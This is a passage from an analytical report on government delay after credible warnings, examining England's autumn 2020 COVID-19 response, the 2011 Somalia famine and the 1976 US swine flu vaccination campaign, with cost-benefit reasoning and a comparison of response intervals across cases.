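Uncertainty excuses some of the delay in the spring of 2020, but much less of the delay in the autumn, when ministers knew how the virus spread, roughly how deadly it was and what a lockdown would do. By then testing was far more widely available, and the government and many of its advisers were the same.

Transmission in England rose over the summer, after the government lifted most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk. By mid-August, infected people in every region were each passing the virus to more than one other person on average, according to Knock and colleagues. On 14 September the government limited social gatherings to six people. On 21 September SAGE recommended that the government consider introducing several stronger measures immediately, including a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to push infections down. The next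 day Johnson announced that pubs would close at 10 pm and asked people to work from home if they could.

In October the government tried different levels of restriction in different areas. The restrictions slowed transmission in most regions but did not stop the epidemic from growing, and ministers spent days negotiating with local leaders over financial support. Johnson announced a second national lockdown on 31 October, and it began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice. That delay was nearly as long as the 53 days between the WHO's declaration and the first lockdown. Infections grew more slowly than in March, but even if they had doubled only every two weeks, they would have increased about ninefold in 45 days.

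Most of this was decision lag. Johnson had heard conflicting advice. The day before SAGE made its recommendation, he had met several scientists, including Heneghan, who opposed another lockdown. He also had to weigh the harm to businesses, schools and people living alone. Ministers understood these harms better than they had in March, but waiting did not avoid them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter or perhaps unnecessary.

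Elsewhere in the UK, Wales was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later. Northern Ireland closed down for four weeks from 16 October, although its advisers had recommended six. Scotland was quicker to impose strict local measures, and the Inquiry found that cases there grew more gradually and that it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Infections in Wales fell during the firebreak but rose again within weeks, so a short lockdown in England in September might have needed a second one before Christmas.

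In late 2020 a more transmissible variant, later named Alpha, spread rapidly from south-east England. The Inquiry called this "entirely foreseeable" and found that all four governments again waited to act until infection levels were critical. England entered its third lockdown in January 2021.

### The response to the Delta variant

The Inquiry judged the governments' response to the Delta variant, which emerged in March 2021 and spread faster still, more favourably. It found that all four had learned from the earlier lockdowns and postponed easing restrictions while more people were vaccinated. On 14 June, Johnson announced that England's last restrictions, due to end a week later, would stay for another four weeks.

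By June 2021, ministers had vaccines as well as more experience. Each week they waited to lift restrictions, vaccination protected more people, so the delay had an obvious purpose and a likely end. The restrictions were also already in force, so ministers only had to leave them in place, whereas acting in September 2020 meant closing businesses that were open.

Ministers were slower when Delta required a new restriction. The government banned most travel from Pakistan and Bangladesh on 9 April 2021 but waited until 23 April to ban it from India, where Delta was spreading. By then, travellers had brought the variant to Britain many times. The Inquiry also found an element of risk in the governments' approach to the second half of 2021, which could have ended disastrously if the vaccines had been less effective. The response to Delta gives some evidence that ministers had learned not to lift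 restrictions too soon, but less that they had learned to impose them in time.

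## The Somalia famine of 2011

Specialists in forecasting famine warned of one in southern Somalia for 11 months before the United Nations declared it on 20 July 2011. This makes it much harder for officials to argue, as they could in the earlier cases, that the warnings were too vague or came from the wrong people. The famine killed about a quarter of a million people.

The governments that could have acted were mostly foreign. Somalia had had no effective national government since 1991, and the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south. Relief came from UN agencies and charities, which relied on money from donor governments. Decisive action here therefore means a large increase in donor funding.

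### From failed rains to a declaration

Famines usually develop slowly. The rains fail, then the harvest. Grain becomes expensive, and herders' animals lose weight and value just as their owners need to sell them. Months can pass before families run out of food, which gives forecasters time to track each step. Two organisations tracked these steps in Somalia: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government's aid agency funded, and the UN's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU).

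Analysts watched rainfall first and then markets. One useful measure is how much cereal a labourer can buy with a day's wage. In the Bay region, the price of red sorghum rose by 240 per cent in the year to June 2011, according to FSNAU and FEWS NET's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. A labourer whose wage had not changed could buy less than a third as much as a year earlier. Survey teams also measured children for signs of malnutrition and asked a sample of households about recent deaths.

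Analysts combine these results on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). The fifth phase is famine, in which at least one household in five has an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition is above 30 per cent, and at least two people per 10,000 die each day (IPC, 2024). *Famine in Somalia* (2012) reports that surveys of 16 places in southern Somalia in July 2011 found malnutrition above the famine threshold in 11 places and the death rate above its threshold in five.

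A declaration of famine can serve as a trigger for action, but it comes too late to be a warning because it relies on malnutrition and death rates, which measure harm that has already happened. At two deaths per 10,000 people a day, 200 people die every day in a region of a million, compared with 37 at the average rate for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010.

### The warnings and the money

FEWS NET first warned of drought in August 2010. In December, regional specialists called for "preemptive action" to protect people's livelihoods, according to ENN, a network for nutrition workers. On 15 March 2011, FEWS NET predicted localised famine in southern Somalia if its worst-case assumptions about the spring rains came true. Several agencies jointly warned that month that famine was likely if the rains failed, which they did.

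FSNAU and FEWS NET counted 16 special warnings besides their regular reports. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Rob Bailey, 2012), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, counted 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings for donors and aid agencies between August 2010 and the famine declaration.

Bailey also compared the warnings with the monthly record of payments to the UN's appeal for Somalia. Funding stayed almost flat until July, at a lower level than in recent years. Donors had given $309 million by 20 July, an average of about $44 million a month, and $625 million by 20 August. They gave more in the month after the declaration than in the previous seven months combined.

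| Possible start | What had happened | Time to the declaration of 20 July 2011 | Time to 20 August 2011, when funding had doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET warns of drought | 11 months | 12 months |
| December 2010 | Regional specialists call for early action | 7 months | 8 months |
| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of possible famine | 127 days | 158 days |
| 20 July 2011 | UN declares famine in two regions | 0 days | 31 days |

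The August warning came from experts, relied on good evidence and reached the donors. It justified inexpensive steps, such as planning and buying herders' animals while they were still healthy. Donors took about a year to act after that warning, and 11 months of that passed before the famine declaration. The March alert is a better starting point for large-scale relief, because by then the forecasters were predicting famine and not just drought. Donors took five months to act after that alert, and four of those months still passed before the declaration.

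### The estimate of 258,000 deaths

Southern Somalia had no register of deaths, so researchers had to estimate the number afterwards. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated excess deaths, meaning those above the number expected without the emergency:

excess deaths = (actual death rate − expected death rate) × population

They calculated this month by month for 42 groups, such as the herders or displaced people in one region. If a survey covered a group in a given month, they used its death rate. Otherwise they predicted the rate with a statistical model, from conditions such as armed conflict, epidemics, the presence of food aid and the amount of cereal a day's wage could buy. They built the model from 205 surveys conducted since 2007. About 40 per cent of the estimated excess deaths were in groups and months covered by a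 survey, and the rest were estimated with the model.

The researchers estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including about 133,000 among children under five. The 95 per cent interval was 244,000 to 273,000, which they warned was probably too narrow. The death rate to expect without the emergency is also uncertain, because nobody can observe it. Two other methods of estimating that rate gave totals of 164,000 and 196,000 excess deaths. The researchers trusted these totals less, partly because neither method gave each group in each region its own expected rate.

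Aid groups say that half of the deaths came before the declaration, according to Axios' *Famine at Somalia's door* (2022). The monthly estimates are consistent with this. Excess deaths began to rise in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011, so more than 50,000 people died between the start of May and 20 July. Relief organised in March might have reached many of them. The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, Philippe Lazzarini, accepted that "we could have done more" before the declaration, according to UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013).

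### Why donors did not pay sooner

In FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), Chris Hillbruner and Grainne Moloney, who worked for the two forecasting organisations, reviewed the warnings. They concluded that however good the forecasts were, preventable food emergencies would continue as long as nobody had an incentive to act early. They were judging their own organisations' work, but a separate review cited by Bailey also found FEWS NET's warnings "excellent and timely".

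Bailey's study, based on interviews with 30 people at donors, aid agencies and forecasting organisations, describes those incentives. An official who pays for relief before a crisis that never comes has visibly wasted public money, while one who pays too late shares the blame with every other donor. Officials get little credit for preventing a crisis because nobody can prove it would have happened. One interviewee said agencies were asking officials to "put their jobs on the line". Warnings about Somalia were also easy to discount because, as an aid worker put it, "the map of Somalia is painted red every year".

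Bailey argued that this caution was expensive. Drawing on a study for the British government, he put the cost of one emergency response to drought in southern Ethiopia at $1,614 million, and the cost of early action at $209 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it is cheaper on average whenever

probability of a crisis > cost of early action ÷ cost of emergency response

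This is 13 per cent for southern Ethiopia and 33 per cent for the Kenyan district of Wajir, where the costs were $85 million and $257 million. A donor could therefore act on forecasts that were wrong more often than right and still save money, even without counting the lives saved. The estimates are rough, though, and aid was easier to deliver in both places than in southern Somalia.

Counter-terrorism law was a more specific obstacle. The United States had listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation, so aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if the group captured their supplies. Aid to southern and central Somalia halved between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States cut its contribution. The US government partly relaxed the restrictions after the famine declaration. Bailey considered whether donors had deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, but called this unproven.

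Donors also had no rule that tied a forecast to a payment. One told Bailey that FEWS NET's February warning about the spring rains was "not useful to unlock resources". Donors wanted figures for malnutrition and deaths, which become available only when it is too late for prevention. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) reports that the agencies had not increased their appeal before the famine declaration because they thought doing so was politically unrealistic. Most of the delay was decision lag, since donors already had the forecasts and repeated briefings.

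### How much lack of access explains

Donors' money could save lives only if agencies could reach people who needed food. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP), the main provider of food aid, withdrew from southern and central Somalia in January 2010 after repeated attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its supplies. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning, and banned another 16 agencies in November 2011, while the famine was still under way. The group also taxed farmers and restricted the movement of people trying to leave.

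Lack of access was therefore a serious constraint, but it does not account for the delay. Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities could still work in areas under al-Shabaab, with some restrictions. Seal and Bailey found that agencies made no collective plan to replace WFP in the 18 months after it left. Agencies also responded rapidly once the UN declared famine, although al-Shabaab still held much of the south. It is uncertain how much more the agencies with access could have delivered if donors had funded them in March.

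The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, and donors were slow there too, even though al-Shabaab did not control the affected areas. But only Somalia had a declared famine. This suggests that donors would probably have been late in Somalia even with good access, and that war and the lack of access did much to make the crisis there so deadly. Seal and Bailey also regarded the war as the main reason the food crisis became a famine.

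The mortality study supports this view. In Checchi and Robinson's model, expensive food and the absence of aid together raised death rates by more than the sum of their separate effects. Death rates did not rise in the same way during an earlier period of expensive food in 2008, when aid was mostly present. The researchers could not determine how much the extra aid of late 2011 contributed to the fall in deaths, because epidemics subsided and a very good harvest followed at about the same time. The funding of August 2011 was large, but it may have contributed less to that fall than its size suggests.

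### The drought of 2016 and 2017

The rains failed again in late 2016 and in 2017. FEWS NET and FSNAU warned in January 2017 that famine was possible, and this time donors and agencies expanded aid within months. The UN declared famine in part of South Sudan that year, but not in Somalia. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi) re-analysed 91 household surveys and found that people still died in the Somali crisis, though far fewer than in 2011.

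The forecasts were not obviously better than in 2011, but other conditions had improved. Al-Shabaab had lost Mogadishu and several other large towns, so agencies could reach more people, and Somalia had an internationally recognised government that wanted their help. Many of the officials also remembered 2011. After that famine, aid organisations had set up a dashboard that compared measures such as rainfall and prices with agreed danger levels. *From early warning to early action in Somalia* reports broad agreement that the dashboard was valuable, but also difficulty in holding anyone accountable for acting on it. The dashboard may have helped, but these changes coincided, so nobody can tell how much.

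The improvement did not last. The rains were poor again in spring 2020, and in August FEWS NET warned that the next two seasons would probably be poor too. Community Jameel's *Dangerous Delay 2* argues that early action could have begun by June or July 2020. In September 2022 the UN's aid chief, Martin Griffiths, was still giving a "final warning" about famine. Generous funding in 2022 helped to prevent one, according to WFP's *Somalia*, although the agency is praising its own programme.

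### Payments tied to a forecast

In 2012 Bailey proposed that donors agree in advance on the forecasts that would release money. A first warning would release money for planning and for measures that are useful even if no crisis follows, and larger sums would follow if, for example, the rains failed. Officials would then not have to defend a separate decision to spend money on an uncertain danger. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has since adopted a version of this and used it in Somalia in 2020, but such funds remain small compared with conventional donor appeals.

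Choosing a threshold is difficult because a low one leads to payments for crises that never come and a high one brings back the delay. In Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives*, WFP's chief economist, Arif Husain, calls for a method of classifying hunger that takes hours instead of weeks. Other experts reply that the slow technical process protects declarations from political pressure, and some think donors focus too much on famine and too little on the stages before it. Basing payments on forecasts would make the speed of a declaration matter less.

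Automatic payments also depend on forecasters and donors having money. In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline for several months. By September 2026, WFP could feed only about 670,000 people a month in Somalia, down from more than 4 million a few years earlier. That month, IPC's *Somalia* (2026) warned of a new risk of famine if floods caused by El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, struck displaced people around the city of Baidoa. The worst of the floods did not come, and by November analysts no longer considered Baidoa at risk of famine, according to UA.News' *Famine risk falls in Baidoa, but 5.3 million face food shortages* (2026). A donor who had paid for famine relief in September would have faced the accusation of waste that officials feared in 2011, even though displaced people in Baidoa were still one phase below famine.

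## The swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976

American health officials were accused in 1976 of wasting money on a crisis that never came, the same accusation that aid donors in Somalia feared. In February the officials identified a new influenza virus, and within six weeks they had persuaded President Gerald Ford to offer a vaccine to the whole country. They vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. No pandemic followed, but some of the people they vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

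*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, reconstructs the decision from official files and interviews. The interviews took place after the campaign had failed, so hindsight may have coloured some memories of private doubts.

### An outbreak at an army camp

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died on 4 February. Most of the influenza at the camp was that winter's ordinary strain, but a few samples contained a virus that the state laboratory could not identify. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus as swine flu in four men, including the one who had died.

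Experts had several reasons to worry. The virus had passed from person to person, which swine flu had not done on this scale since the 1920s. Few people under 50 had antibodies to it. Both of its surface proteins differed from those of the influenza then circulating, and pandemics had followed such changes in 1957 and 1968. It also resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans.

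There was also evidence against a pandemic. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, estimated that up to about 230 recruits were infected, but only 13 soldiers are known to have been hospitalized or died. Nobody isolated the virus from an outbreak elsewhere. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, three days before the CDC identified the virus. Officials still could not rule out its return, because the 1918 virus had caused an early outbreak in the spring and then spread widely only in late summer.

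The warning passes all four tests of credibility. It came from experts, was backed by good evidence that the virus could spread between people, and reached the president. It also implied a feasible action, because manufacturers had time to make a vaccine before the next winter.

### Odds that never reached the president

The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most of those present later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, thought one very likely. Nobody argued over these figures at the meeting, because the experts saw them as personal judgements and not science. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making vaccine.

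Over the next two weeks, the odds disappeared from the discussion:

- 13 March: David Sencer, the CDC's director, completes a memo that describes a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and calls the decision "go or no go".
- 15 March: David Mathews, the health secretary, asks for the probability and hears that it is unknown. He then writes to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".
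- 22 March: Ford also hears that a pandemic is possible but that its probability is unknown.
- 24 March: Ford asks a meeting of scientists whether anyone objects to mass vaccination. Nobody does, and he announces that he will ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that an "unknown" risk had to be greater than zero, and that this was enough reason to act. He argued that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had not spent the money because the risk was only 2 or 5 per cent.

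Mathews had also merged the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If the virus had a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and a 2 per cent chance of being that deadly if it spread, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. If both chances were 20 per cent, it was 1 in 25. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory, wrote in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that nobody at the committee meeting had equated the new virus with that of 1918.

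Sencer later blamed a member of Mathews's staff for raising the comparison with the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, wrote that the CDC had deliberately played it down. But Sencer's memo gave the 1918 death toll near the top of its list of facts.

### From the announcement to the suspension

| Date (1976) | Event | Days since 12 February |
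|---|---|---|
| 12 February | CDC identifies swine flu | 0 |
| 24 March | Ford announces the campaign | 41 |
| 15 April | Ford signs the funding law | 63 |
| 12 August | Ford signs the liability law | 182 |
| 1 October | Vaccinations begin | 232 |
| 16 December | Government suspends the campaign | 308 |

President Ford's announcement of the vaccination campaign was not binding, so by a strict count the government took 63 days to act, from the first credible warning to the law that funded the campaign. No event counts as a trigger, because none ever put the danger beyond doubt.

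Vaccinations did not begin for another 169 days. Trials showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms or fevers. In June insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without cover. Congress showed little urgency about helping them until early August, when an unknown disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratories ruled out swine flu within days, but Congress was already advancing a bill that officials had sought since June, and it became law less than two weeks after the scare began. People who claimed that the vaccine had harmed them now had to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

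On 11 October three elderly people died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The deaths were a coincidence. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some would inevitably die just after a vaccination. Most of the states soon resumed, and by 16 December the campaign had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous flu season.

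The campaign cannot explain why no pandemic came, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix in February, months before anyone received the vaccine.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In late November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. About 5,000 Americans developed the syndrome every year anyway, so some cases were bound to follow vaccination by chance. To find out whether there were more cases than chance would explain, CDC staff surveyed neurologists in 11 states and compared the rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

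By January 1977 the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome appeared to be 11 times higher with vaccination than without, but it was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. If these rates held for all 40 million people vaccinated, about 380 of them developed the syndrome and 20 died. An 11-fold risk would mean that the vaccine caused about 350 of the 380 cases. Epidemiologists debated whether doctors had simply looked harder for the syndrome in vaccinated patients, but according to Sencer and Millar, most concluded that the excess was real.

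Officials suspended the campaign before they had these estimates, partly because they could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured. Protection from the virus would have far outweighed such a small risk during a pandemic, but no pandemic occurred, so the vaccine had no benefit to justify the risk.

### Making the vaccine and using it

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised Sencer for tying together two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished their usual supply for the year. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they normally did at that point, production could not restart for several months. The decision to make vaccine was therefore urgent in March, but the decision to inject it could have waited until the summer.

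One committee member, Russell Alexander, wanted to stockpile the vaccine unless the virus reappeared. On 10 March he asked what evidence would make the government switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling. Nobody answered him, and he was not among the scientists at the White House. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on an agreed signal, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

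Without such a signal, officials had no clear reason to reconsider. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". Ford had also committed himself in public, and Sencer and Millar later agreed that the campaign's status as a presidential initiative had made it harder to change or stop.

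Other governments responded to the same outbreak with smaller programmes. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Canada's advisers recommended vaccination for about half the population, leaving out healthy children and most adults aged 40 to 65.

### The defence of immediate vaccination

Sencer argued against stockpiling the vaccine because influenza would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in days. CDC officials estimated that most vaccination programmes would take two to three months, while a pandemic strain would become widespread in less than two months.

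Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the March announcement, disagreed by June. He proposed training volunteers in advance so that they could vaccinate a whole area in one or two days. One state health commissioner claimed that within six weeks his staff could have reached everyone they were ever going to reach. Neustadt and Fineberg noted that the CDC's estimate was based on a six-day week even in an emergency. These claims were never tested because there was no second outbreak.

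Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination as the best use of the available science in an unprecedented situation. Sencer and Millar argued that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the campaign's $137 million budget was tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. Doctors had also used influenza vaccines for years without finding a serious problem.

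This is a strong defence of the decision in March to make the vaccine, but a weaker one of starting vaccinations in October. By then swine flu had not broken out anywhere else, even during the southern hemisphere's winter.

### When early action is worth the cost

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the best choice depends on the odds. Suppose that a pandemic would cause $10,000 million of harm if nobody had prepared for it, and that its probability is *p*. The government has three options:

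- Wait: This costs nothing unless a pandemic comes.
- Vaccinate now: This costs $500 million, including side effects, and reduces the harm from a pandemic to $2,000 million.
- Stockpile: Making and storing the vaccine costs $100 million. If a pandemic comes, using the vaccine costs another $400 million, and the late start means that the harm falls only to $4,000 million.

The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

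wait = 10,000p

vaccinate now = 500 + 2,000p

stockpile = 100 + 4,400p

| Probability of a pandemic | Wait | Stockpile | Vaccinate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 144 | 520 |
| 2% | 200 | 188 | 540 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 540 | 700 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 980 | 900 |

If the government can only wait or vaccinate everyone now, vaccinating costs less on average when *p* is above 6.25 per cent (500 ÷ 8,000). If it can also stockpile, acting costs less than waiting when *p* is above about 1.8 per cent (100 ÷ 5,600), because stockpiling is cheap and does not commit the government to anything further. Vaccinating now is better than stockpiling only when *p* is above about 17 per cent (400 ÷ 2,400).

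With these numbers, an adviser who privately thought the chance was 2 per cent should have favoured a stockpile, and one who thought it was 20 per cent should have favoured immediate vaccination. The advisers did not compare their estimates, so they could not see that they disagreed.

The example also shows why the speed of vaccination mattered. If a late start reduced the harm only to $8,000 million, all three options would cost the same at a probability of 6.25 per cent, and a stockpile would never be the cheapest. Sencer's position was close to this. A real stockpile would also have saved little money, since vaccine accounted for $100 million of the $134 million in his original estimate. Its main advantage was that it delayed injections, which could not be undone, and let officials discard any vaccine they did not use.

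### Whether false alarms slow later responses

Neustadt and Fineberg expected the CDC's next proposals to meet accusations of crying wolf, and there were early signs of this. In February 1978 the government asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk from influenza. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had not approved the request by March, when Neustadt and Fineberg stopped following events. But a House subcommittee was also refusing to act until it received an overdue report on liability, so distrust was not the only cause of the delay.

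Califano had also replaced Sencer in February 1977. He said he wanted a director of his own choosing, but many health professionals thought he was punishing Sencer for the campaign. Officials who believed this had reason to be more cautious about the next warning.

Other evidence suggests the damage was limited. On 29 January 1977 ordinary influenza broke out in a nursing home in Miami, and the only vaccine against it was mixed with the suspended swine flu vaccine. Califano released the mixture for high-risk people 10 days later, after a public meeting of experts. The episode also encouraged preparation. Before 1976, American health officials mostly planned for a pandemic only once a new virus had appeared, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, but afterwards began to plan in advance.

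When another swine flu virus spread in 2009, commentators immediately recalled 1976 (Government Executive, *Flu's Fine Line*, 2009), but the US government still ran a vaccination campaign. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that although officials paid careful attention to the lessons of 1976, public views of the vaccine's safety and desirability did not match the government's messages. This suggests a problem of public trust, but it does not show that memories of 1976 caused the problem or that officials acted more slowly.

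The WHO declared the 2009 outbreak a pandemic, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. According to Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, wrote that the WHO had dropped the requirement for severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. They blamed rigid adherence to existing plans, not a conspiracy with drug companies. *Heading off the next pandemic* repeats the WHO's count of about 18,500 deaths, but that count included only confirmed cases, and the true toll was much higher. The virus did spread worldwide, so the alarm was wrong only about the pandemic's severity.

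The 2009 alarm may have made some governments slower to react to COVID-19, but Taiwan and South Korea also experienced it and acted quickly in 2020. False alarms probably harm later responses somewhat, but that harm cannot be separated from other causes of delay in any of these cases.

How officials describe a risk may affect how much trust they lose. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC would have kept more of its credibility if Sencer had spelled out the uncertainties. If a warning gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there should be no disaster nine times out of ten, but people can take that into account when judging the warning only if they have heard the figure.

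## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The swine flu scare of 1976 was the only one of the five crises in which the government acted decisively without a trigger, and the only one in which the predicted harm never occurred. In the other four, governments acted decisively within about a month of the trigger, and most of the delay came before the trigger.

| Crisis | First credible warning (earliest and latest defensible dates) | Trigger | First decisive action | Warning to trigger | Trigger to action | Warning to action |
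|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 2001 | 4 December 1998; 6 August 2001 | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | Order to land all civilian aircraft, 11 September 2001 | 36 days to 33 months | Less than a day | 36 days to 33 months |
| Financial crisis | About 2000; 9 August 2007 | Lehman's bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Bailout law, 3 October 2008 | 403 days to about 8 years | 18 days | 421 days to about 8 years |
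| COVID-19 in the UK | 3 January 2020; 30 January 2020 | Officials learn the scale of the outbreak, 13 March 2020 | Lockdown, 23 March 2020 | 43 to 70 days | 10 days | 53 to 80 days |
| Famine in Somalia | August 2010; 15 March 2011 | Famine declaration, 20 July 2011 | Donors' funding doubles by 20 August 2011 | 127 days to 11 months | 31 days | 158 days to 12 months |
| Swine flu | 12 February 1976 | None | Funding law, 15 April 1976 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 63 days |

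The ranges are wide because people can reasonably disagree about which warning was the first credible one. Counted from the fairest start date in each case, the warning-to-trigger interval was 229 days for the attacks, 1,115 for the banking crisis, 43 for COVID-19 and 127 for the famine. This interval made up about 80 per cent of the total delay for COVID-19 and the famine, and nearly all of it for the attacks and the banking crisis.

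The 43-day delay for COVID-19 is the shortest in the table, but it was still far too long for a virus that spread so quickly. English cases grew by about 21 per cent a day in early March 2020, and at that rate an outbreak becomes more than 3,000 times larger in 43 days.

The interval between trigger and action is short partly because of how a trigger is defined. Often the best evidence that decision-makers had stopped doubting a danger is that they acted, so anyone looking for the trigger will tend to find it just before the response. For the financial crisis, the interval is 18 days if measured from Lehman's failure but 421 days if measured from the day credit markets seized up. The attacks of 2001 and the famine declaration are safer examples because their dates do not depend on what governments did next.

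England's second wave of COVID-19 does not fit the pattern, because ministers had little reason to doubt the danger by September 2020. Their scientific advisers recommended considering stronger measures on 21 September, but the second lockdown began 45 days later.

### Failure to see the danger

The simplest explanation for a long delay is that officials did not see the danger. This accounts for much of the delay before 2008 and for part of Britain's delay in February 2020.

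But it cannot explain the delays in Somalia, where forecasters had briefed donors repeatedly, or in England in the autumn of 2020, when ministers had already been through one wave. It is also a poor explanation for the delay in early 2001, when nobody seems to have disputed the danger from al Qaeda but the deputies took until September to agree on a response.

Donors may, however, have heard the forecasts about Somalia without really believing them. In a 1997 paper on preventing wars, the political scientists Alexander George and Jane Holl argued that leaders have a motive to doubt a warning if accepting it would force them into a difficult decision. If they are right, whether officials believe a warning depends partly on what they would then have to do. The aid worker who remarked that the map of Somalia was red every year gave a reasonable ground for doubt, but also a convenient one for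 anyone who would otherwise have had to find the money.

In 2010, Christoph Meyer and three colleagues developed the related idea that a warning is an attempt to persuade, so its success depends on the evidence and also on who gives it, how they put it and whether the recipient trusts them. Richard Clarke, for example, lost his direct access to cabinet members under Bush.

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins separated recognising a danger from giving it priority and from mobilising people to deal with it. Priority is a useful addition because an organisation can see a danger clearly and still put its staff elsewhere, as the FBI did with mortgage fraud. The book's main examples, including the September 2001 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron, were all disasters, so they cannot show how often leaders deal with such dangers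 in time.

### Lack of a plan

American agencies responded differently at home and abroad in the summer of 2001. Apart from the lack of specific threats at home, the best explanation is that the domestic agencies had no plan. Having plans helped Taiwan and South Korea respond to COVID-19.

Research on a larger number of emergencies supports this. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* draws on interviews and on records of 81 outbreaks in Uganda between 2018 and 2022, including some in animals or plants. Officials responded fastest to the kinds of outbreak they had often dealt with before and to viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The researchers attributed the faster response to these fevers to greater fear of them and to existing preparations, but could not easily separate the two effects in their data.

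Several of the governments that responded slowly already had plans. Britain had a pandemic plan in 2020, though it was for influenza. The US Treasury wrote "Break the Glass", its plan to buy mortgage securities, five months before Lehman failed. In the autumn of 2020, English ministers could have reused the lockdown they had imposed six months earlier.

The cases seem to differ in whether officials had the authority to act on their own. A military commander in the Gulf could both see the threat reports and order the response, and the Federal Reserve could lend to banks on the day markets froze. The Treasury had a plan, "Break the Glass", but needed a vote in Congress. A plan that still requires a difficult political decision may save time after a crisis breaks out, as this one perhaps did when the Treasury went to Congress five days after Lehman's bankruptcy, but it does little to make that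 decision happen sooner.

### What voters reward

Incentives can explain why politicians put off such decisions even when they see the danger and have a plan. The best statistical evidence comes from American natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters reward a president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who have lost crops, and for spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties, and estimated an equation of this form:

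vote share = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

Vote share is the percentage won by the president's party. Damage and spending are measured per person over the three years before the election, on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country, such as the state of the economy. These controls make it possible to test whether the party did better than usual in a county after spending more there.

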